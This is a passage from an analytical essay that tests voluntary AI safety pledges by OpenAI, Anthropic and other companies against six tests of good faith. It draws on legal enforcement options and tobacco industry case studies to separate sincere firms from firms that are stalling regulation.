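OpenAI and Anthropic can point to the outside assessments they agreed in the autumn, but the Accord probably had little to do with them, because both companies had promised to admit outside researchers more than two weeks before they signed it. Both arrangements also fall short of the third layer as the companies wrote it, which calls for an auditor to assess whether all the controls work. OpenAI's assessors each have a narrower task. The other four signers, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, will provide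 a better test. They can show progress by naming an auditor and saying what it may examine and publish.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which exposes them to the same antitrust risk as the chemical producers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The risk is real, but a company could also use it as an excuse to do little. Congress could remove it by authorising the companies to agree on safety standards.

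### The four texts against the six tests

| Test | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | Weak: companies would act "immediately", but only on future models | Some: a public framework by February 2025 | Weak: no dates | Weak: evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Independence | "External red-teaming", by testers the company picks | No requirement | "Independent external auditor or evaluator", whom the company picks | "Qualified independent evaluators", with no rule on who picks or pays |
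| Freedom to publish | The company reports on its own tests | The company reports, except for sensitive commercial information | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board | "Non-sensitive findings", with no rule on who decides what is sensitive |
| Stopping condition | None | Partial: "not to develop or deploy", past limits the company sets | None: "any issues are remediated" | None: "fail-safe mechanisms", but no trigger |
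| External verification | None: outsiders test models, not compliance | Companies explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part | Yes, on paper: whether controls are "operating as intended" | Partial: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Sanctions | None | None | None: "it may make sense to codify these steps" later | None: governments "recognize the need" for clearer liability |

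Signing was easy in every case, so it was weak evidence of good faith. The Seoul pledge became informative only in February 2025, when twelve of the twenty companies produced a document.

The pledges' provisions for outside checks have improved. The 2023 pledges only called for outsiders to look for faults in the models. In the Accord, companies agreed for the first time as a group to have an outsider check whether their controls work. But the auditor reports to the board, so the public may not learn the result. The Accord does not prevent a sincere company from publishing the auditor's conclusions.

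The pledges have become weaker on stopping conditions. Neither 2026 text contains a threshold, and Stanciuc notes that the Paris signers agreed on no shared limits on risk. A shutdown mechanism lets a company stop a model but doesn't oblige it to do so in response to any particular finding. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text is too weak.

The Seoul promise still stands, and it makes no exception for a rival's conduct. Anthropic's current policy makes its promise to delay depend on what its rivals do, and OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous system. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. Either company could reply that the Seoul text lets each signer define an intolerable risk, and that one more model adds less risk if others are already on sale. That reply is consistent with the wording,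 which is the problem with a joint pledge that commits companies to stop but lets each one set its own limit.

The strongest sentence in the Paris text commits the signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this adds depends on the authorities, since companies must already obey binding standards and the United States, home to several of the largest signers, did not join. Governments may also have mixed motives. According to Global News, Canada signed shortly after announcing a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, another signer.

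### What the law could do about a broken pledge

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Any penalty beyond a moral one has to come from laws outside the pledges.

The broadest American law of this kind bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A company can break this law by failing to keep a voluntary promise, if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The commission has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A first breach usually leads to an order, and large fines come only if the company breaks that order.

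An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities. His dual role could make the commission better informed or less willing to challenge companies that the president has praised for policing themselves.

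A regulator can enforce a promise only if it is specific enough for a breach to be clear. Publishing a framework by February 2025 is specific enough, but "empowering trust and safety teams" is not. Vague wording made Wang and colleagues' scoring difficult, and it would also help a company in court.

States can also act, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents whatever the outcome, as the tobacco litigation did. None of the four joint pledges gives outsiders that power.

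Companies also risk fines under state laws that require them to follow their own frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could include a false claim to have kept the Accord. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

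Laws like these penalize companies more readily for breaking a promise than for making a weak one. Because the company still writes the framework, the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. Still, a modest framework that a company must follow may protect people better than an ambitious one it can ignore. Legislators can limit how far companies weaken their promises by setting minimum contents for the frameworks.

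### Pledges as prototypes for law

The best defence of voluntary pledges is that governments can obtain them quickly, learn from them and then legislate. Wang and colleagues point out that pledges let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal without focusing only on legal risk, and that one text can apply in countries with very different legal systems. A regulator that had fixed detailed tests for AI models in 2023 would probably have had to rewrite them within a year.

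Pledges can also outlast laws and orders. President Biden followed the companies' 2023 commitments with an executive order on AI that October. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody revoked the commitments.

The Seoul pledge fits this defence well. Companies wrote safety frameworks, other people compared them, and in September 2025, sixteen months after the summit, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one. Legislators could require this with some confidence because a dozen companies had already shown that they could produce a framework. SB 53 might have passed without Seoul, since three leading developers had frameworks before the pledge, but the pledge made the practice far more common.

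The 2023 commitments fit it less well. The companies offered them as a stopgap until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier models. Meanwhile the companies repeated some of their promises, including one in the Paris text to disclose capabilities and limitations. Nobody had monitored the 2023 commitments, so the governments in Paris had little official evidence on how well they had worked. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris statement, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

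A pledge works as a prototype for legislation if it produces evidence that legislators can use and the companies do not then oppose the law that follows. The Accord's signers wrote that they would carry out its controls "regardless of whether this is required", so a law requiring those controls should add little burden for a sincere signer. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles, including independent third-party evaluation. Each company's lobbying on that bill will be better evidence of its good faith than its signature on the Accord.

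## Delaying firms that pass the tests and sincere firms that fail them

A company can also misrepresent its position on a law. Between 1999 and 2003, governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty of the World Health Organization (WHO). Philip Morris stressed its "common ground" with the WHO in public while its rivals openly opposed the treaty, so anyone judging the companies by their public lobbying would have trusted Philip Morris the most. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, read the companies' internal documents and found that Philip Morris was meanwhile looking for allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty.

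The tests can pass a delaying firm, or fail a sincere one that has an innocent reason for refusing to do what they require. A stricter test catches more of the delaying firms but also fails more of the sincere ones.

### The cigarette companies' voluntary code

From 1999 to 2001, British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International prepared an alternative to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which they called Project Cerberus (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008). The companies wanted a global voluntary code overseen by an independent audit body, and they wanted to focus attention on preventing youth smoking.

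BAT took advice on how to make its proposals believable. The accountancy firm KPMG offered to help BAT build a "credible proposition" and to point out weaknesses, so that nobody would see the plan as a "spoiling tactic". This account comes from *KPMG*, a page on TobaccoTactics, a University of Bath project that monitors the tobacco industry and is very critical of it.

In September 2001, the companies announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards without the audit body. They may have left it out because of cost or disagreement among themselves, but it was also the part most likely to embarrass them.

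The announced version of the standards would have failed the test of external verification. The planned version is a harder case, because it included an audit body and so would have passed on paper. But the American group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids complained in 2001, in *Campaign Joins World Health…*, that the standards were much weaker than regulations many countries already had. Even honest auditors would have certified companies for following rules weaker than those laws.

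The lack of auditors seems to have mattered. CorpWatch's *Absolving Your Sins and CYA* describes a 2008 BBC investigation that caught BAT breaking its own marketing standards in Malawi, Mauritius and Nigeria. The company had advertised and sold single cigarettes, which a child can afford more easily than a packet, and had sponsored branded music events open to all ages.

The code did not stop the WHO's member states from adopting the treaty in 2003. Weishaar and colleagues found no sign that the companies' voluntary measures had a substantive effect on the international talks, although the measures seem to have helped the companies get listened to in some national debates.

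### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI) launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a nonprofit to fund research on ending smoking. PMI promised it $80 million a year for 12 years, according to *Heated tobacco products*, a critical study of the industry's newer products. The Foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the tobacco treaty when he worked at the WHO.

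On paper, the Foundation did well on the tests that concern research. Its funding was large and long-term, and it said that its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and pledge agreement guaranteed an independent research agenda and strict protection from conflicts of interest. *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'* (van der Eijk, Bero and Malone, 2018) checks this claim by analysing the text of all three documents. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage, reports, based on a review of the governing documents, that PMI's money depended on the Foundation working towards goals that matched the company's own. The president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year.

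The most important condition limited the subject of the research. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, found that the 2018 pledge agreement tied the funding to "tobacco harm reduction". In practice this means moving smokers to less dangerous products, such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which PMI sells. The Foundation's researchers could therefore study whether smokers switch to these products, but the agreement did not pay for research on taxes or advertising bans. Anyone who read the agreement could have seen who chose the research questions.

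In 2020 the Foundation and PMI revised the agreement. They changed "free from influence" by PMI to "free from improper influence", and added a clause saying that nothing in that section stopped the Foundation from exchanging information with the company. The new wording no longer rules out all influence, so someone has to decide which influence is proper. An observer who checked the agreement only in 2018 would have missed the change.

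Legg and colleagues also collected more than 700 items on the Foundation's activities over four years, including reports, tax returns and event programmes. They compared these with a list of strategies that companies have used to influence science and found marked similarities. Some of these similarities are weak evidence, because any body that funds work on harm reduction, however sincere, will publish papers that favour e-cigarettes over other measures.

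Other findings are harder to explain innocently. On one publishing platform, where authors invite their own reviewers, the Foundation invited one of its grantees to review its paper. The grantee praised the paper and declared no conflict of interest. The journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine articles on the tobacco treaty, all by the Foundation's grantees or staff. Its editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the Foundation at the time, which the journal did not declare. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine articles, citing "credible concerns" about the editing. Legg and colleagues concede they cannot tell whether the links affected the decision to publish.

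According to its critics' summary in TobaccoTactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, the Foundation defended itself as an independent funder that supported the treaty and wanted measured regulation. In early 2019 it invited the WHO to work with it on "a rapid reduction in the use of lethal cigarettes", according to *Public health round-up*, a news column in the WHO's journal. One article that it funded accepted that wariness of tobacco companies was understandable, but argued that they could play a key role in paying for research on quitting. This argument has some merit, because many smokers fail to quit and might gain from a safer product, and tobacco companies already pay for much of the research on such products. Refusing their money could mean that less research gets done.

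The WHO refused, as the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada already had. The deans objected to the source of the money, regardless of the findings. Their policy is defensible given the industry's record, but it makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because even a sincere foundation will end up with weaker grantees and more self-published reports if reputable scientists stay away. The boycott does not explain the undeclared interests, though, and PMI could have removed one objection at no extra cost by letting the Foundation study whatever it liked. Those two facts count more against the Foundation than its resemblance to earlier industry bodies.

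### Three sincere firms that would look like stallers

A small company may refuse an audit simply because it cannot afford one. Suppose a maker of cleaning fluids has sales of $20 million and a profit of $1 million. A full audit costing $600,000 would take most of its profit, but would be a negligible expense for a rival with sales of $20 billion. Allen's *Trust, but Verify*, a commentary on research into the food industry, criticizes this research for often grouping small businesses with multinationals.

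The small firm could make a cheaper commitment by joining a pool of 30 such firms that audited three of them each year, chosen by lot. Each firm would pay $60,000. A delaying firm would still dislike a one-in-ten chance of being audited each year. At almost no cost, the small firm could also give up any right to block publication of research on its products.

Security secrets can make a sincere firm and a delaying firm look the same. A safety report on a plant that stores chlorine might find that a faulty valve on one tank could release enough gas to kill people 3 kilometres away. The neighbours would have a strong interest in reading the report, but so would anyone who wanted to attack the plant. A sincere firm would withhold the details to protect people, and a delaying firm would give that reason in public while withholding them to avoid paying for a new valve.

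The two firms would behave differently if the regulator offered to send an inspector bound to secrecy. The sincere firm would lose little by agreeing, while the delaying firm would have to replace the valve. The United States adopted something similar for chemical plants in 1999. Plants had to give the government their worst-case accident scenarios, which Congress kept off the internet for fear of terrorism but let people read in government reading rooms.

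Suppose the third firm has 30% of the market for a cheap solvent that injures the workers who use it, and the safe substitute costs more. If it alone stops selling the solvent, rivals take over 28 of every 30 units it sold, so the firm loses the business and injuries fall by only about 2%. Its refusal to stop alone looks like stalling. Anthropic made a related argument against pausing alone.

A sincere firm can promise to stop once companies with 80% of sales have promised the same. Governments also make conditional commitments. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs could take effect only after countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A delaying firm might make the same promise if it expected the condition to fail. The firm's later actions can help distinguish the two, because a sincere firm has reason to recruit its rivals or support a law that binds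 them.

In all three cases the first refusal is weak evidence of delay, because it has an innocent explanation. If the firm also refuses the cheaper audit, the secret inspection or the conditional promise, that explanation doesn't explain the second refusal.

### The playbook argument

Critics of a company often skip these distinctions and argue from its resemblance to the tobacco industry. Their argument has this form:

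1. Tobacco companies funded research and made public pledges in order to delay regulation.
2. This company funds research and makes public pledges.
3. So this company is trying to delay regulation.

The fact that delaying companies fund research and make pledges does not show that a company doing so is delaying. That conclusion would also require that sincere companies seldom do these things, and there are clear exceptions. American vehicle makers helped pay for the Health Effects Institute, which confirmed findings that hurt them, and nuclear operators promised to inspect one another and did so. If sincere companies fund research as often as delaying ones do, then funding research is not evidence of either sincerity or delay.

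The argument is stronger when its second premise describes something sincere companies rarely do. An observer has good reason to suspect a company that withdraws a finished study because it would hurt the company in court, or that lets its lawyers pick the scientists. The comparison with tobacco then adds very little, because the conduct would look just as bad if no cigarette company had ever done it.

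### Snowdon's critique and the researchers' answer

The fullest attack on the argument is Snowdon's *The Corporate Playbook* (2025). Snowdon works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has taken donations from tobacco companies. This connection is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

Public health researchers have sorted the tobacco industry's political tactics into six groups: lobbying and commissioned research, building alliances, offering voluntary alternatives to laws, legal action, discrediting opponents, and financial inducements. They have since found most of the same tactics among producers of alcohol, food, baby formula and many other products. Snowdon mainly objects that none of the 35 studies in one review of this work compared these industries with a harmless one. Any organised group might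 use the same tactics when a law threatens it.

He then uses anti-smoking campaigners as a comparison group. Staff of the British charity Action on Smoking and Health wrote two accounts of how they won England's 2007 ban on smoking in public places. They described building a coalition, commissioning research within months and setting out to "split the opposition". They also worked with a law firm to warn pub and restaurant owners that their employees might sue. By Snowdon's count, the campaign used five of the six tactics.

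Snowdon also denies that the list of tactics predicts anything useful. If companies always use the same methods, the methods cannot explain why they win some fights and lose others. He adds that researchers cannot infer motives from results, and cites a study of the alcohol industry's submissions to an Australian inquiry on drinking in pregnancy. The government declined to require warning labels, and the researchers concluded that it cared more about the industry's finances than about unborn children. They had examined submissions from five industry groups and none of the other 87.

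Snowdon accepts that the tobacco industry had a distinctive playbook, because its executives suppressed evidence and hid what they knew about cigarettes. He objects to critics extending the comparison to ordinary politics. One of his examples is a 2025 article in the *British Medical Journal* that likened a 2014 press release by four British bookmakers to the cigarette companies' Frank Statement of 1954. Both documents promised responsible conduct, but a sincere bookmaker would make the same promise.

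His comparison is least helpful for judging safety pledges. He concedes that campaigners less often use one of the six tactics, offering a milder alternative to a proposed law, and a voluntary pledge made under threat of regulation is such an alternative. His own claim that any industry would behave this way under similar pressure is also untested. He treats makers of medicines and baby formula as benign, but campaigners have boycotted formula makers over their marketing since the 1970s.

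Much of the researchers' answer predates Snowdon's paper. They say their lists are meant to help officials recognise and counter industry influence, which does not require the tactics to be unique. They explain the resemblance between industries by pointing out that companies in different industries share directors, hire the same public relations firms and sometimes campaign together. They can read tobacco companies' motives in the companies' own files. Snowdon quotes one group of researchers who admitted that campaigners' methods resemble the industry's and suggested that campaigners may want to beat the industry at its own game.

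Both sides have a point, because they use the list for different purposes. It helps an official predict what a soft drink company will do about a proposed tax, since nearly every company lobbies, sincere or not. For the same reason, it is almost no help in judging whether the company means what it promises. The researchers go beyond their evidence when they infer bad faith from common tactics and then, as some do, recommend shutting whole industries out of policymaking. A company's financial interest in the outcome may justify excluding it from meetings where officials draft the rules, whether or not it is sincere.

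### When firms know the tests

A delaying firm can also learn from published tests what it has to imitate. KPMG's 1999 advice to BAT shows how such imitation can work. KPMG recommended a public commitment from the board to "deal with the smoking and health issue", extensive funding of research and a showy exit from the industry's defensive trade association, while assuring BAT that it did not need a strategy to leave the tobacco business. As early as 1973, a BAT official had called a voluntary limit on television advertising in Hong Kong "a phony way of showing sincerity", according to Tobacco in Australia's *Industry efforts to discourage smoking*.

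The Foundation's founders could also work from published standards, but imitation does not always succeed. Cohen (2021), in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, judged the Foundation against criteria for tobacco-funded research that she and her colleagues had drawn up years before it existed. She found that it still failed them, partly because of recent changes to its governing documents.

| Test | A cheap way to pass | What makes that harder |
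|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | Spend money on something the firm wants anyway | Ask for a cost that falls on the firm only if it breaks its word |
| Independence | Guarantee it in the bylaws but restrict the subject | Let outsiders choose the questions |
| Freedom to publish | Give up the veto but fund only safe questions | Announce every study before it starts, and again let outsiders choose the questions |
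| Stopping condition | Set the trigger where nothing will reach it | Ask which past events would have set it off |
| External verification | Hire a friendly auditor to check an easy code | Have someone else assign the auditor, and compare the code with existing laws |
| Sanctions | Attach a large penalty to a vague promise | Have a trustee hold the money and an outsider declare the breach |

Spending and formal independence are the easiest signs of good faith to fake, because a firm can spend money and write independence into its documents without giving up anything it values. The hardest to fake are a deposit that a trustee controls and a precise stopping condition that an outsider judges. A firm that accepts these only for show is still bound by them, as DuPont was by the C8 Science Panel.

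Irrevocable rights to publish rank just behind, though they are worth little if the firm has chosen questions whose answers cannot hurt it. The remaining weakness is that a firm can pass every test on the day it announces a pledge and amend the terms three years later, as the Foundation did. A firm could guard against this suspicion by promising to publish any amendment a year before it takes effect, which would give legislators time to act.

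### The costs of the two errors

Trusting a delaying firm can expose the public to a hazard for years, but wrongly accusing a sincere one also does harm. The firm loses customers and staff, and other companies learn that voluntary efforts earn them no credit. Scientists may also avoid research that would have helped people. Allen warns that treating companies as "guilty until proven innocent" brings out the worst in them, although he thinks it is fair for serial offenders.

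Let *p* be the chance that a firm is delaying, *H* the harm from trusting a delaying firm, and *W* the harm from distrusting a sincere one. Distrust is the cheaper mistake to risk when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

Suppose distrusting a sincere firm does $10 million of harm. If trusting a delaying firm would also do $10 million of harm, as it might with a minor pledge about advertising, the public should withhold trust only when delay is more likely than not. If the pledge concerns a chemical plant whose failure would do $990 million of harm, the public should withhold trust when the chance of delay is above 1%. The burden of proof then moves from the firm's critics to the firm, which has to show that it is almost certainly sincere.

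Anyone can abuse this reasoning by naming a terrible harm to shift the burden. Snowdon objects that a cover-up requires something to cover up, and gives the example of claims that mobile phone masts cause cancer. The harm has to count in proportion to the chance that the hazard is real. If that chance were one in a thousand, the $990 million would shrink to about $1 million, and distrust would make sense only if the chance that the firm was delaying were above 91%. But the firm often holds the best evidence on whether the hazard is real, as the vinyl chloride producers did in 1973. If it keeps that evidence secret, the public should not give it the benefit of a low estimate of the hazard.

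Legislators can also act on distrust in ways that do less harm than an accusation, such as asking for a deposit or passing a law. A sincere firm would lose little from either, because it meant to keep its promise anyway. If that cut the harm of wrongly distrusting a firm from $10 million to $1 million, the threshold for the advertising pledge would fall from 50% to about 9%.

Allen proposes such a scheme. A government sets a target and a timetable, for example for salt in food, and companies supply data but have no say over either. An independent body monitors progress, and a law passed in advance takes effect as soon as the industry misses a milestone. The law never affects a company that meets its targets. The threat of regulation has to be real. Canada announced targets for trans fats in 2007 and promised to regulate if companies had not met them within two years, but its ban did not take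 effect until 2018. Allen says that going straight to regulation is safer where a government cannot keep industry out of the monitoring.

Allen also argues that health outcomes matter more than motives. This is persuasive for salt, because officials can measure salt every year and a missed target means some more years of salty food. With a nuclear reactor, or an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the first bad outcome could be the disaster itself. The law would then need an earlier trigger, such as a failed inspection or a late audit. If no such warning sign exists, the binding rule has to be in place before the hazard exists.
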